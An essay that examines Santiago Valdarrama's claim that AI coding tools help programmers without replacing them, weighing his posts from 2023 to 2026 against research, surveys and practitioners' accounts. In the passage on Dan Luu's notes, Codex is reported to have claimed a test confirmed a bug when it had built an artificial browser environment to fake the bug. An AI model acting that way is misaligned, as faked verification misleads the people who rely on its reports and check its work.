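# Santiago Valdarrama's argument that AI coding tools help programmers but do not replace them

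## What has Valdarrama said about AI and programmers?

Santiago Valdarrama is a software and machine learning engineer who teaches AI engineering, which means building products on top of AI models. He posts on X as @svpino. Since January 2023 he has argued that AI tools make programmers more productive without removing the need for them. He has made this case mostly in short posts, many of them jokes or jabs, and his claims vary slightly between them, so the dates and exact words matter. Most of the posts survive on two sites that copy from X. LunarCrush ranks posts by the attention they get, and SuperX profiles popular accounts. In spring 2026, SuperX put his following at about 449,000.

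### From enterprise software to teaching

Valdarrama earned a bachelor's degree in information technology from the University of Camagüey in Cuba in 2004 and moved to the United States in 2009. According to the CV he keeps on GitHub under the name Santiago, he joined Levatas in 2010 as a senior software engineer, then became its director of engineering in 2016 and its director of computer vision solutions in 2018. While there, he helped deliver software for IBM, Dell and HSBC. In the last job he lists, he led a small team building a platform that adds human review to machine learning models as they are built into products.

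Valdarrama earned a master's degree from Georgia Tech in 2019. He describes it as a degree in computer science with a specialization in machine learning, but Real Python, a tutorial site he has written for, lists it as a master's in machine learning.

Valdarrama's view that new technology adds to what engineers can do predates ChatGPT. In *From Software Engineering to Machine Learning*, a DataTalks.Club podcast interview from about 2021, he objected to the host's use of the word "transitioning" for the move between the two fields. He preferred to speak of adding machine learning to the skills he already had. He argued that software engineers already provide a lot of value, and that those who learn machine learning are "augmenting the impact" they can have.

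Valdarrama now teaches a live course at ml.school and runs a YouTube channel called Underfitted. The machine learning company Outerbounds described him as an engineer, educator and freelancer when it announced a public conversation with him in *From Theory to Practice*.

### Three things "replace" can mean

A coding assistant is an AI tool that suggests or writes code while a programmer directs each step. GitHub Copilot was the best-known example in 2023. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which Valdarrama uses, carries out a whole programming task by itself, including editing files and running tests. In *No Work for Coders*, the education company DeepLearning.AI describes the early progress of AI coding tools, from completing single lines of code in 2020 to generating complex programs. Vibe coding means telling an AI what to build and accepting the code without understanding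 it.

Replacement, where AI does the work without the programmer, can apply to a task, one worker or the whole occupation. Valdarrama described a case of task replacement on 4 January 2023. He had given ChatGPT more than 200 lines of JavaScript and asked it to translate the code into Python. Two minutes later he had a version that "worked flawlessly", and he estimated that this had saved him a couple of days. ChatGPT did the translating, but it did not replace Valdarrama as a worker, because he chose the task and judged the result.

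A worker loses out when an employer no longer needs them, but the occupation disappears only when employers no longer need anyone to do that kind of work. Augmentation means that AI helps programmers produce more while they remain necessary. AI could still take over many of their tasks, and there could be fewer programmers, a possibility that is easy to miss in Valdarrama's most famous post.

### The slogan of January 2023

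On 5 January 2023, the day after the JavaScript post, he published a post that read in full, "AI will not replace you. A person using AI will." It has 5.3 million views and about 42,000 likes, according to SuperX.

Half of this statement is a warning, though people can easily take it as reassurance. Valdarrama says in the first sentence that AI will not take the reader's place, and predicts in the second that someone who uses AI will. He evidently means readers who do not use AI themselves, although he doesn't say so. He also doesn't mention programmers, so "you" could be anyone with a job.

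Suppose AI doubles what each member of a ten-person programming team can do. If the company has no more work than before, it can keep the five who use the tools best and let the others go. Valdarrama's ten-word slogan would then be true for the five who left, and the company would still need engineers. If the company instead wants twice as much software, all ten can stay, provided they all learn the tools. The slogan fits either outcome because he doesn't say how much work there will be.

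The slogan therefore does not imply that "engineers will still be needed", which is a separate claim about the occupation. The person using AI need not be an engineer. If a product manager with a coding agent could build and maintain what the engineering team used to build, the slogan would still hold, but the engineers would be gone. To conclude that engineers have a future, Valdarrama also needs the premise that the person who wins with AI must understand software. He does not supply that premise in January 2023, but he tries to in much of what he posts from 2024 onward.

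His productivity threads from that winter focus on the competitive half of the message. On 6 January he began a 16-part thread with "11 ways ChatGPT saves me hours of work every day" and told readers they would never outcompete people who use AI effectively. He addressed this thread explicitly to people who write code. It drew 5.4 million views, slightly more than the slogan, and nearly 27,000 bookmarks, compared with about 2,300 for the slogan. He posted the same opening again on 11 February.

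A shorter version for LinkedIn, which survives in outline in Learning Ecosystems' *9 ways ChatGPT saves me hours of work every day*, gives a good idea of what he was using the chatbot for:

- explaining code and improving existing code
- rewriting it in the correct style, or with the idioms of the language
- simplifying it
- writing test cases and documentation
- exploring alternatives
- tracking down bugs

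Nearly every item on Valdarrama's list requires an existing program and a programmer who knows what it is for. He never hands over a whole project. For Valdarrama in early 2023, "a person using AI" meant a programmer with a coding assistant, and it would have been hard to read the phrase any other way.

### From non-users to non-engineers

There are fewer surviving posts on programmers and AI from the next year and a half or so. On 8 August 2024 he asked, "If you aren't using GitHub Copilot to write code, can you tell me why?" More than 1,100 people replied. When GitHub released a free version that December, he called it probably the biggest news of the year for developers. In both posts he assumes that programmers should use Copilot, and neither post is about whether it might make them unnecessary.

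He came closer to that subject on 1 September 2024, in a post about people who say AI is all you need to write code. He wrote that none of them are developers and that every one of them "has no clue about what good software looks like". He compared them to someone who plays a racing game on an iPad and calls himself a Formula 1 driver. In his 2023 slogan he had predicted trouble for programmers who ignored AI, but here he was criticizing AI enthusiasts who could not program. The post begins to fill in the missing premise, but its argument is weak because it addresses who makes the claim rather than whether the claim is true, and "every single person" is plainly an exaggeration.

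He did not always hold to the new position. On 9 March 2025 he defended an "indie hacker", someone who builds and sells software alone, who had reportedly made a game in a week that brought in $100,000 a month. Experienced game developers were furious, and Valdarrama told them that a person with agency was "out-earning decades of technical experience and studies". The indie hacker was still a programmer of a kind, so the example doesn't clearly contradict the idea that deep engineering knowledge decides who wins, but it is hard to square with it. Eight days later he advertised his services at $1,000 an hour "to fix your vibe-coded mess".

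In the second half of 2025, Valdarrama began to criticize vibe coding regularly. In August he described meeting a man who could not tell the programming languages Python and C++ apart and believed he could build anything with AI. In November he denied that anyone could vibe-code a complex business system such as Salesforce, drawing on his wider argument about what software requires. On 20 December he wrote about explaining to a man who had vibe-coded a software product what a mess the code was. The man answered, "So?" Valdarrama concluded that such people care only about bringing their ideas to life, so they are free of worries that would stop an engineer. He added that there was an important lesson in this but did not say what it was.

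On 6 October 2025, somebody announced on X that OpenAI "just killed n8n", a tool for automating workflows. Valdarrama replied with an ironic list of other supposed killings, including Google by ChatGPT, laptops by tablets, and native apps by web apps. He added "Just like GPT-5 killed software engineering", referring to the model OpenAI had released that August. The irony is that everything on the list still exists. But the list only addresses whether something disappears, not how much it declines. Desktop computers, which he also lists, survived the laptop with a much smaller share of the market, so that example might not reassure a programmer worried about finding work.

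He also likes to make the kind of "X is dead" claim he was mocking. In March 2023 he announced that "Instagram is dead", predicting that AI would generate every image on social media within three to five years. That post has 16.5 million views according to SuperX, three times the slogan's total. He declared a standard Python command dead in August 2025 and prompt engineering, the skill of wording instructions to an AI, dead in February 2026. Readers should probably allow for similar exaggeration when he defends software engineers.

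By early 2026 he was returning to the subject every few days. In January he asked why Anthropic still hired engineers. At the start of February he advertised his course with the line "If you think AI will replace engineers don't join." He said the course was for people who believed that the winners would be "those who understand and master the fundamental engineering principles" behind software. Here he finally put his denial that AI will replace engineers together with his claim about which engineers will succeed. He also kept his older demand that engineers learn AI tools, writing on 10 February that nobody can become a software engineer today without learning AI-assisted and agentic coding. So by this point, in his view, a successful engineer needs both the fundamentals and the tools.

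On 5 February Valdarrama said that managers who fire their teams because a stranger online declared coding dead "kind of deserve" what is coming to them. So he accepts that programmers can lose their jobs because of a false belief about AI. A week later he ridiculed the phrase "software engineering is dead" by saying that nobody's mother is going to build a grocery app with AI whenever she needs one. He may well be right that customers won't make their own software, but a company could still make the same app with far fewer engineers.

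### How often he has said it

The public copies of Valdarrama's posts are too incomplete to show how often he has rejected the idea that AI is ending software engineering. He has posted more than 49,000 times, and the LunarCrush page, captured in mid-February 2026, holds about a hundred posts selected by engagement. He rejects or mocks the idea in at least five of them, one from October 2025 and four from the three weeks after 24 January 2026. Those dates don't establish that he has been doing so more often, because the page has few posts from before about 23 January 2026, and a similar burst in 2023 could be missing simply because people had stopped engaging with it.

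The copies also need careful reading because LunarCrush removes many numbers and runs the posts Valdarrama quotes into his own text. For example, "CODING IS DEAD" appears under his name but comes from someone else's complaint about the phrase.

Outside X, the record for 2023 and 2024 is sparse. Web searches on his views of Copilot, his newsletter and his interviews from 2024 turned up no further statements from him on the question. The description "since January 2023" is fair for the slogan, but the earliest explicit example among these posts of the stronger claim, that the occupation will survive, is the ironic list of October 2025.

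### What he sells

Valdarrama earns money from engineers who want to keep up with AI. The advertisement of 1 February 2026 for his course promised to make students "an order of magnitude more productive and skilled". What appears to be the sales page for the same course, ML School's *Learn to Build AI & Machine Learning Systems That Don't Suck*, is aimed at developers who want to solve real-world problems with AI. He also consults, and said in January 2026 that half of that work was helping companies run open-source models for large numbers of users.

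AI companies also pay him for posts. His X profile has a "Collaborations" link, and he discloses partnerships in the posts. Between September 2025 and February 2026, his partners included Nebius, which rents out the chips that AI models run on; Apify, which makes tools for collecting data from websites; Trigger.dev, a platform for running AI agents; OutSystems, an app-building company; and Genspark, which sells an all-purpose AI workspace. He opened the Genspark thread with "Virtual assistants should be scared", so he is evidently willing to suggest that AI threatens an occupation other than his customers' own.

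Augmentation is a convenient belief for someone who sells courses and promotes sponsors. An engineer who expects to be out of work in two years has little reason to buy a course, and one who thinks AI tools are useless has no reason to buy it or click on a sponsor's link. This does not make Valdarrama insincere, since he was talking about augmenting engineers in 2021 and is willing to annoy the AI industry. In December 2025 he complained that ChatGPT had become "dumber", and a month later he warned that subsidies were keeping the price of AI artificially low. The course advertisement still deserves less weight than his other statements, because in it he picks out his buyers by whether they believe engineers will survive.

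## Why does Valdarrama think software still needs engineers?

Valdarrama's surviving posts give four reasons to expect that software will still need engineers: someone has to decide what to build, design it, find what is wrong with it, and take responsibility for it. No single post makes the whole case, and the grouping is not his. The reasons about design and finding faults stay close to his own words, while the other two required more reconstruction.

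### Deciding what to build

On 12 February 2026, Valdarrama mocked the idea that anyone's mother would build a grocery app with AI, but he gave no reason. He may only have meant that ordinary people struggle with technology. Three hours later he sent his respects to the mother of a user called @pamelafox, and said he had spent hours teaching his own father to hang up the phone. But the example also works as an argument about requirements, or what a program has to do for its users.

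Suppose the mother asks a coding agent to "build me a grocery app". If she wants a shopping list, she may well get a good one in minutes. If she wants to take orders from her neighbors, she has specified almost nothing about how the app should work. When the shop runs out of someone's oat milk, should the app send another brand, and can it cost more? Who checks that the substitute contains no nuts? If the eggs arrive broken, does the customer get money or store credit? How much does the customer get back if a discount applied to the whole order? Cheese sold by weight has no final price until someone cuts it, so the bill may exceed what the customer's bank approved. If the extra charge fails, does the order still leave the shop? If the connection drops and the app tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

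Until someone answers these questions, nobody can say whether the code is correct. The answers make up a specification, a statement of what the program must do. By February 2026 Valdarrama was spending most of his time writing specifications. In a post on 28 November 2025, he saw "a massive opportunity" for anyone who can identify a company's problem and convince the company that they can solve it, and added that nobody cares which programming language they use. This supports the idea that choosing the problem is the valuable part, but it hardly suggests that the person choosing must be an engineer.

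The idea is old. In *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks (1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential part is working out what data there is, how it fits together and what should happen when. The accidental part is expressing this in a programming language and making it run on a machine. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote. He also thought clients usually don't know what they want, or even which questions they will have to answer.

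Brooks derived a limit from this. If a share *a* of the work is accidental and a tool eliminates that share, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The speedup is twofold if half the work is accidental, and tenfold only if nine-tenths is. This is awkward for Valdarrama, who promised in his course advertisement to make engineers "an order of magnitude more productive". For AI to deliver most of that gain, either about nine-tenths of an engineer's work must have been accidental, or AI must now do some of the essential work too.

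Brooks was also wrong to doubt that there could be a general way of generating programs from a statement of the problem. Coding agents now do this routinely. He recommended quick prototypes because he thought clients couldn't specify a program correctly until they had tried some versions of it. Agents can build prototypes very quickly, so the mother could find out what she thinks about substitutions by trying three versions of her app in an afternoon, without an engineer.

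The programmer Fang-Pen Lin put the argument in terms of information in *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (March 2026). A request for a login page fits a huge number of possible pages. Asking for a blue button rules some of them out but leaves the shade unspecified. Asking for a second security check leaves a choice between a text message, an emailed code, a fingerprint and a hardware key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that nobody can compress a message below the information it contains without losing some of it. Lin argues that the same limit applies to software, so anyone who wants one particular program must supply enough information to pick it out, whether in English, in tests or in code.

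An agent can fill many of the gaps with sensible defaults. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions allow about a million different grocery apps, so specifying one takes 20 bits of information. If each decision has a conventional answer that would suit the client 95% of the time, the missing information falls to about 6 bits, which helps explain why one-line requests often give decent results. But the chance that all twenty defaults suit her is only about 36%. Lin accepts that this is good enough for software with "nothing to lose". He thinks requirements grow faster than usage, since a site with ten million daily users has to deal with privacy law, attackers and promises about uptime.

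An agent can also ask clarifying questions. On 3 February 2026, Valdarrama shared an instruction for Claude Code to "ask clarifying questions" whenever requirements are ambiguous. He would probably not need it if agents always did so unprompted. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing better questions, starts from the premise that an agent may silently adopt one plausible interpretation and carry on.

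In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents find out what a client wants by asking questions. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and had agents question a simulated client before building the software alone. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. This result strongly supports the objection, though the simulated client was easier to deal with than Brooks's client because the researchers had given it the complete requirements. With the real clients behind the tasks, on average about three in ten of the requirements missing from the first request came out only after the first quarter of the conversation.

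Somebody still has to answer the agent's questions, as Valdarrama could point out, but the person who knows the refund policy is the shop's manager. The *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school teacher who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had AI build it, then tested it and got the bugs corrected without expert help. She co-wrote the paper and was already skilled with software, and this is only one small app, but she made the decisions herself. An engineer adds most where the client wouldn't know there was a decision to make. The mother, for example, would think of refunds but might never consider that a dropped connection could charge a card twice.

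She may not want an app at all. Amjad Masad, whose company Replit sells an AI app builder, told Platformer that within three years people will use fewer apps and have agents use them on their behalf. Valdarrama made a similar point the day after the grocery post, when he recommended an AI assistant and wrote that only nerds care about coding agents. He said mothers, friends and neighbors want something that "does real things for them". But an assistant that orders groceries still needs a shop with working software, so engineers would still be needed, though their work would be further from the customer.

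### Designing complex systems

On 26 November 2025 Valdarrama quoted a user who had told him, "If you understand architecture principles and best practices then yes absolutely." He answered that he had been building software for years and did understand them, and that nobody could vibe-code Salesforce, SAP or any other complex enterprise app. (SAP makes software that large companies use to run their finances and supply chains.)

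He explained why the next day, comparing vibe coding a complex application to entering the Minotaur's labyrinth without Theseus' thread. He wrote that you go in circles with the model while things that used to work break, the code bloats and the solutions become over-engineered. His argument assumes that each part of a large system constrains many others, so someone has to keep the design coherent as it changes.

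In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) saw the first of these symptoms in apps far simpler than Salesforce. They had three AI systems build four small web apps, each in four steps. One app scheduled workshop speakers and had a rule that a speaker could fill only one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the earlier rule. The app kept running, so a user who didn't check the old rule would not have noticed. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) gives an example of going in circles, in which a vibe coder pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI without understanding them.

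In the same post Valdarrama made a more general claim, that "your ability to vibe-code software is inversely proportional to its complexity". Nobody has the evidence to confirm a relationship that exact. *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, a literature review from July 2026, found too little evidence even to say which kinds of task vibe coding works better for. Taken literally, the formula is also less discouraging than he intended. If ability equals a constant divided by complexity, it never reaches zero, and a better model raises the constant, so a model twice as good could handle an app twice as complex with the same success. The limit would then move as models improve, whereas the day before he had flatly said no. He seems to know that it moves, because in February 2026 he joked about how he reacts every time Claude Code gets something right on the first attempt that he had called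 impossible for AI.

Valdarrama quoted a reply claiming that people who understand architecture can vibe-code enterprise software. If that is true, he is wrong that nobody can. But the reply supports his conclusion about engineers more than he acknowledged, because it concedes that the work requires knowledge engineers have. Such a person would probably not be vibe coding anyway, since someone who chooses the architecture, tells the agent to follow it and checks that it did is directing the agent as an engineer would. If the reply is right, though, software may need fewer engineers, because one good architect with several agents might do what used to take a team.

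A more serious objection is that few companies want to rebuild all of Salesforce, only the part they use. A Fortune essayist (2026) describes how his team built its own interface on top of a vendor's product, which became "a glorified database" that he doesn't expect to renew. A business can avoid a lot of complexity this way, but it still has to store its data safely. In *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, Rachel Laycock (2026) writes that once a business depends on an app someone built over a weekend, it matters whether customer data is protected, what happens when another service the app relies on fails, and whether anyone will understand the app in two years. Laycock is chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, which has an interest in the answers, but her questions would apply to the homemade interface as much as to Salesforce.

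### Finding what is wrong

When Valdarrama offered in March 2025 to fix vibe-coded messes for $1,000 an hour, he was assuming that AI produces faults its users can't repair. On 29 November that year he wrote that code without automated tests "is as good as broken code", and urged readers to learn testing even if they had to go into debt. On 4 February 2026 he wrote that many people were shipping AI-generated code without looking at it, and that this code often "looks fine and passes a quick glance" but doesn't work underneath.

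An example from Vir and colleagues shows what he means. A user asks an agent to add promotional codes to a shopping app. The agent adds a box and a button, and when a customer enters a valid code, the screen shows "Discount applied!" The program calculates the lower price but doesn't display or save it. Someone testing the app by clicking around would see the message and could easily assume the feature works.

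Professionals miss faults like this too. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport describes a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who wrote to him in January 2026, enthusiastic about Claude Code, which he guessed had cut a week's task to two days. Months later the engineer wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said he had never had such quality problems before, and he has gone back to writing most of his code by hand. He also admitted that carefully reviewing generated code before accepting it was easy to skip when everyone was trying to go ten times faster. This is one man's account, and it is stronger evidence against unreviewed AI code than against AI code in general.

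Valdarrama's statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. On 19 January 2026 he wrote that 68% of developers "spend more time debugging AI code than writing new code", citing an unnamed survey of software engineering leaders and practitioners. The source is probably *Beyond CodeGen*, for which Harness surveyed 500 such people at organizations with at least 250 developers. In that survey, 67% of developers said they spend more time debugging AI-generated code, and 68% said they spend more time resolving security vulnerabilities. Neither group was comparing this with time spent writing new code, so a developer whose debugging had grown from one hour a week to two could have said yes.

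If this is the right survey, Valdarrama or someone he copied attached the security figure to the debugging question and added a comparison that respondents did not make. The results were also a year old by then, as Harness (2025) published them on 8 January 2025. Harness sells a platform for releasing software and catching releases that fail. In the same survey, 83% of developers said AI had made software development more efficient.

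Harness is not the only source of this complaint. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI code took longer than expected (VentureBeat, 2025). The extra work may since have shifted from debugging to reviewing. In a newer Harness survey, covered in ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*, 81% of developers said they spend more time on code review. A research firm conducted that survey for Harness in April 2026, questioning 700 people at large enterprises.

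All this shows that someone or something has to find the faults, and agents can do that too. One of Newport's readers replied that he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review Claude's work, and that he also has the AI fix bugs that reach customers. Valdarrama is enthusiastic about such tools. He ended the post about people shipping unread code by recommending a product meant to address the problem, and four days later he promoted "a 100% automated QA team" in which AI writes the tests and agents run them. QA, or quality assurance, means finding faults before customers do.

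AI checkers catch many software faults but not all. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four apps, and the best of three AI models, given the best prompt, found 26. Their own tool, which is not an AI model and relies on the user to state the expected behavior by clicking through the app, found all 30. However, it could express fewer than half of the faults that had arisen naturally in their earlier trials.

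Valdarrama could better reply that a test needs a standard of correctness. If an agent writes tests from the faulty discount code, they may only confirm that the message appears. Somebody has to know that the total was supposed to fall. Brooks similarly pointed out that even a perfect mathematical proof of a program's correctness establishes only that the program meets its specification. But this reply turns the argument from debugging back into the argument from requirements, and the shop's manager, who need not be an engineer, also knows that a discount should lower the price.

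On 31 January 2026 Valdarrama wrote that most companies have no automated tests and no code review process, and the next day he added that these included some of the world's largest corporations. He meant that people who can fix this have a huge market. But another difficulty for his argument is that those companies got by with badly tested software when humans wrote all of it, and they may be just as tolerant of it when AI writes it.

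### Answering for the result

On 4 February 2026 Valdarrama wrote that companies will usually "laugh you out of the room" if you propose replacing their staff with unsupervised AI. The post makes clear that he prefers "AI + Humans" to "AI alone", although the LunarCrush copy is missing the sign between the two phrases. He recommended having a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them, and said this simple step makes many more uses possible. His example was a research agent that sends ideas to a user on Slack and waits for approval.

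He was writing about control and about people in general, so his point shows a need for engineers only if someone must be answerable for software and only a person who understands it can be. Being answerable is different from being able to do the work. If the grocery app charges 3,000 customers twice, an agent may find and fix the cause faster than any human, but the company still needs someone who had the authority to release the app, can explain to the bank what went wrong, and stands to lose something if it happens again. In Newport's story, the boss threatened the engineer even though Claude wrote the features. This reason would hold even if agents wrote perfect code, unlike the argument from debugging.

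However, companies may care less about supervision than Valdarrama thinks. Three hours after saying that companies would laugh at unsupervised AI, he complained that people were shipping AI code without looking at it. Both can be true if companies require approval in principle but employees approve the code without reading it. In the Harness survey from January 2025, 60% of organizations had no formal process for checking AI-generated code for errors or vulnerabilities.

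Even people who review code carefully before approving it may not understand it well enough to answer for it. Another of Newport's readers, a former engineering manager, spent several days reviewing a bug fix that Claude had written. The fix passed a strict code review by colleagues, but a week later its nominal author could barely explain it.

How many engineers this takes depends on what approval involves. Suppose a company's agents propose 300 changes a day. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each, that is 75 hours of work, or a day's work for nine or ten people. At one minute each, it takes five hours, which one person can do in a day. If the company only wants someone to confirm that the app does what the business asked for, the approver might not be an engineer.

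Valdarrama doesn't say how thorough the approval should be. His own experience suggests that a person can keep track of only a few agents at once, since he was running four to six that month and usually couldn't remember which was working on what. Laycock imagines experts designing the platforms and safeguards within which other people and agents build "thousands of features", rather than inspecting each change. She expects this to make experienced engineers more important. It would also let a small number of them be responsible for a very large amount of software.

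## How has Valdarrama's own work with AI changed since 2023?

In January 2023, Valdarrama was using ChatGPT to translate, explain or tidy up pieces of code. By February 2026, coding agents were writing most of his code, while he wrote specifications and reviewed the results. By August 2026, he had reportedly stopped reading the code.

### Early doubts about what models can do

On 11 October 2024 he wrote, "Large Language Models don't reason. Thank you Apple". He was probably referring to a paper released that week, in which Apple researchers found that models did worse on school math problems when the numbers changed or the problem included an irrelevant detail. He drew no conclusion about programming, but the post fits his advice that year, which was to let Copilot suggest code and have the programmer make the decisions.

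His doubt didn't limit what he tried for long. On 27 January 2025 he called DeepSeek R1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, the best one available, and said he had been building a Tetris game with it. Six weeks later, defending the indie hacker whose game had angered professional developers, he wrote that people were realizing that "AI has changed the rules". The old rule seems to have been that experience and study decide who succeeds in software. This claim doesn't contradict his post about reasoning, since a model that doesn't reason could still save a determined person a lot of work.

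There is little record of his own routine in the rest of 2025. On 19 December he presented a programming environment and wrote that with it, all of your time goes to writing specifications and managing agents and "0% goes to writing the code". He was describing a product, but within two months his own work looked fairly similar. On 27 January 2026 he agreed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. A few hours earlier he had warned that people who "outsourced their thinking" to AI wouldn't know how to function once it became expensive.

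### From instructions to goals

On 5 February 2026 Valdarrama gave two prompts that show what he had begun to hand over. The first is "Rewrite this function using a hash map instead of nested loops." He called this imperative prompting, because the user tells the model how to do the job. The second is "This function is too slow. Make it faster without changing what it returns." This is declarative prompting, in which the user states a goal. He said a new version of Opus, an Anthropic model, had made it possible for the first time. (The LunarCrush copy drops the version number.)

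If the function looks for customers who appear twice in a list of 10,000, nested loops compare every customer with every other, which takes about 50 million comparisons. A hash map lets the program go almost straight to the entry it wants, so about 10,000 lookups are enough. Whoever types the first prompt has already worked out that the loops are the problem and that a hash map will fix it, so the model only has to make the change.

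With the second prompt, the model has to work out why the function is slow and choose how to fix it. It might use a hash map, sort the list first, or save the answer and reuse it. This is real engineering, which programmers study for years to do well. But the programmer has still noticed that something is slow, traced it to this function, decided that it is worth fixing, and said what must stay the same.

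It also brings a new risk. If the agent saves old answers, the function will return the right result in a quick test but an outdated one after somebody adds a customer. This violates the prompt's requirement that the function return what it did before, but to catch it, the user has to think of testing the function after adding a customer. A programmer who had asked for a hash map would probably never have had this problem.

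On the other hand, the result of the second prompt is easier to check without reading any code. The user can run the old and new versions on the same lists and compare the answers and running times. To check the result of the first prompt, someone has to open the function and look for a hash map. Stating goals therefore makes reading the code less necessary, whether or not Valdarrama saw it that way in February.

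He admitted that the declarative version "doesn't always work", because the agent sometimes needs more context, but said his success rate was much higher than ever before. On 3 February he shared standing instructions for Claude Code, including to describe its approach and wait for approval before writing anything, to list what could break after each change, and to start every bug fix by writing a test that reproduces the bug.

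That evening he joked about Claude Code succeeding at things he had called impossible. But a day later he dismissed stories of great applications built overnight as "all bullshit", and said there was "absolutely no chance" that non-developers were getting anything of value from a single prompt without significant manual work. He based this on having used the models every day since they were far worse. That experience is relevant, but it had also led him to the predictions he was joking about.

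### From writing to reviewing

On 6 February he wrote that he had gone from "a 90/10 split between writing/reviewing code to around 20/80". He added that English was becoming his most-used programming language, although Python was sometimes still easier.

The split leaves out specifications, which he said on 12 February were "most of what I'm doing now". If both posts are taken literally, specifications take more than half of his time and writing code takes a fifth of the rest, which is less than a tenth of the total. Both posts give impressions rather than measurements, and they don't quite agree. On 7 February he said he was writing "way less code" than ever, but on 12 February he said he still wrote "a lot of code", mostly things he couldn't describe properly or the model couldn't get quite right.

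This leftover code shows a limit of specifications, since a programmer sometimes discovers what he wants only by writing the code. The model's own failures should become rarer as models improve, but it is less clear that a better model would help someone who cannot say what he wants.

He also said on 7 February that he felt more in control of what he was building than at any point in his career, though he wasn't sure agentic coding was good overall. Five days later he was losing track of his agents and forgetting to check on ones that had finished. "Models aren't the bottleneck anymore. I am," he wrote. He may have had more say over what got built while knowing less about what his agents were doing at any given moment.

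Less than a week earlier, he had said that the biggest bottleneck was context, meaning the information an agent has about the project. Both posts went on to recommend a product that addresses the bottleneck they described, Augment's Context Engine in the earlier post and Warp's Oz in the later one, so neither diagnosis is strong evidence on its own. But others have also reached the later diagnosis. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before.

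Osmani's answer is to have Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of incoming changes for him. Valdarrama was doing something similar on a small scale. On 11 February he recommended a command that makes Claude Code report on how a person uses it, and said he liked to have Claude summarize the report because it contained so much information.

### From reading to testing?

On 4 February 2026 Valdarrama called it "terrifying" that so many people shipped AI-generated code without looking at it. By August he had reportedly stopped reading AI-written code and was judging it by its output. Searches did not turn up the original post, so his wording, his reasons and whether he meant all of his code are unknown. His surviving posts stop in mid-February, and nothing shows how his position changed.

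If the report is accurate, he changed his practice, since in February he was reviewing "way more than ever before". Whether he also contradicted himself depends on which faults worried him, because his February post named three kinds and judging by output deals with each very differently.

One was "broken contracts", where one part of a program stops giving other parts what they expect. For example, a function that used to return a price in cents might start returning dollars. An ordinary test will catch this if somebody has written one.

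Another was race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous events finishes first. For example, two customers might buy the last carton of milk at the same instant. If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 orders, a person who places 100 trial orders has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a machine that places 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Checking the output can therefore reveal the fault, but only with more tests than a human could run by hand.

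In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu (2026) argues for testing on that scale instead of reviewing code. Luu spent a decade at the chip company Centaur, which did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. Around 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, and about 80% of the machines were generating new tests at random. Rerunning all the old tests took three months, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before each change. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu thinks typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many per person, so their fear of giving up review seems misplaced.

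It is a strong argument against treating human reading as the safe option. But Centaur employed about 20 test engineers for about 20 designers, so about half of its technical staff worked on finding faults. A processor also has an exact definition of correct behavior, which most business software lacks. A company that stops reading code without building anything like Centaur's system is adopting only the easier half of its method.

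Luu also gives a good example of how output can mislead, and why anyone judging by it needs a test that the agent doesn't control. He asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and claimed to have confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried it by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug.

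The third fault on Valdarrama's list was duplicated logic, and testing may not help with it at all. If an agent writes the refund rule in two places, the program works correctly until someone changes only one copy. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues that there is no good way to measure whether code is maintainable, because the damage takes months or years to appear. He says experienced engineers can notice it earlier, but they can hardly do that without reading the code. He also asserts, without figures, that vibe-coded projects decay into a mess, but his point about measurement doesn't depend on that claim.

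Florian Herrengt sketches a scene of where this could lead in *AI is removing the middle class of software engineering* (2026). A team is on its fourth attempt to fix a strange bug, and even Anthropic's Fable model can't find the cause. When someone asks where the data comes from, the person who worked on the feature answers, "actually I don't know. Let me ask Claude." Claude produces a long, confident answer, and neither of them knows whether any of it is true. The scene is illustrative and doesn't come from a study, and it matters only when the agent fails. But tests would not help this team much, because they already know the program is broken and no one understands it well enough to say why.

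A 2026 talk published by AI Engineer takes a position between reading all the code and reading none of it. It contrasts a speaker who had deleted his code editor with another who told developers to read every line, and recommends moving human oversight to the whole system. For example, developers can run a new version in "shadow mode", where it handles real requests but users never see its answers, and make it easy to go back to the old version. Such oversight would catch some faults that tests miss, but not duplicated logic.

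Whether anyone needs to read the code also depends on the kind of software. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) thinks that owning software requires understanding it, but allows three cases where nobody needs to read the code: trying out an idea, making something for personal use, and cyberattacks, where other people bear the risk. Valdarrama said on 10 February that he had built a couple of dozen agents and put only three into production. If most of his code never reaches a customer, he can reasonably leave most of it unread and still be terrified by people who ship code they haven't read.

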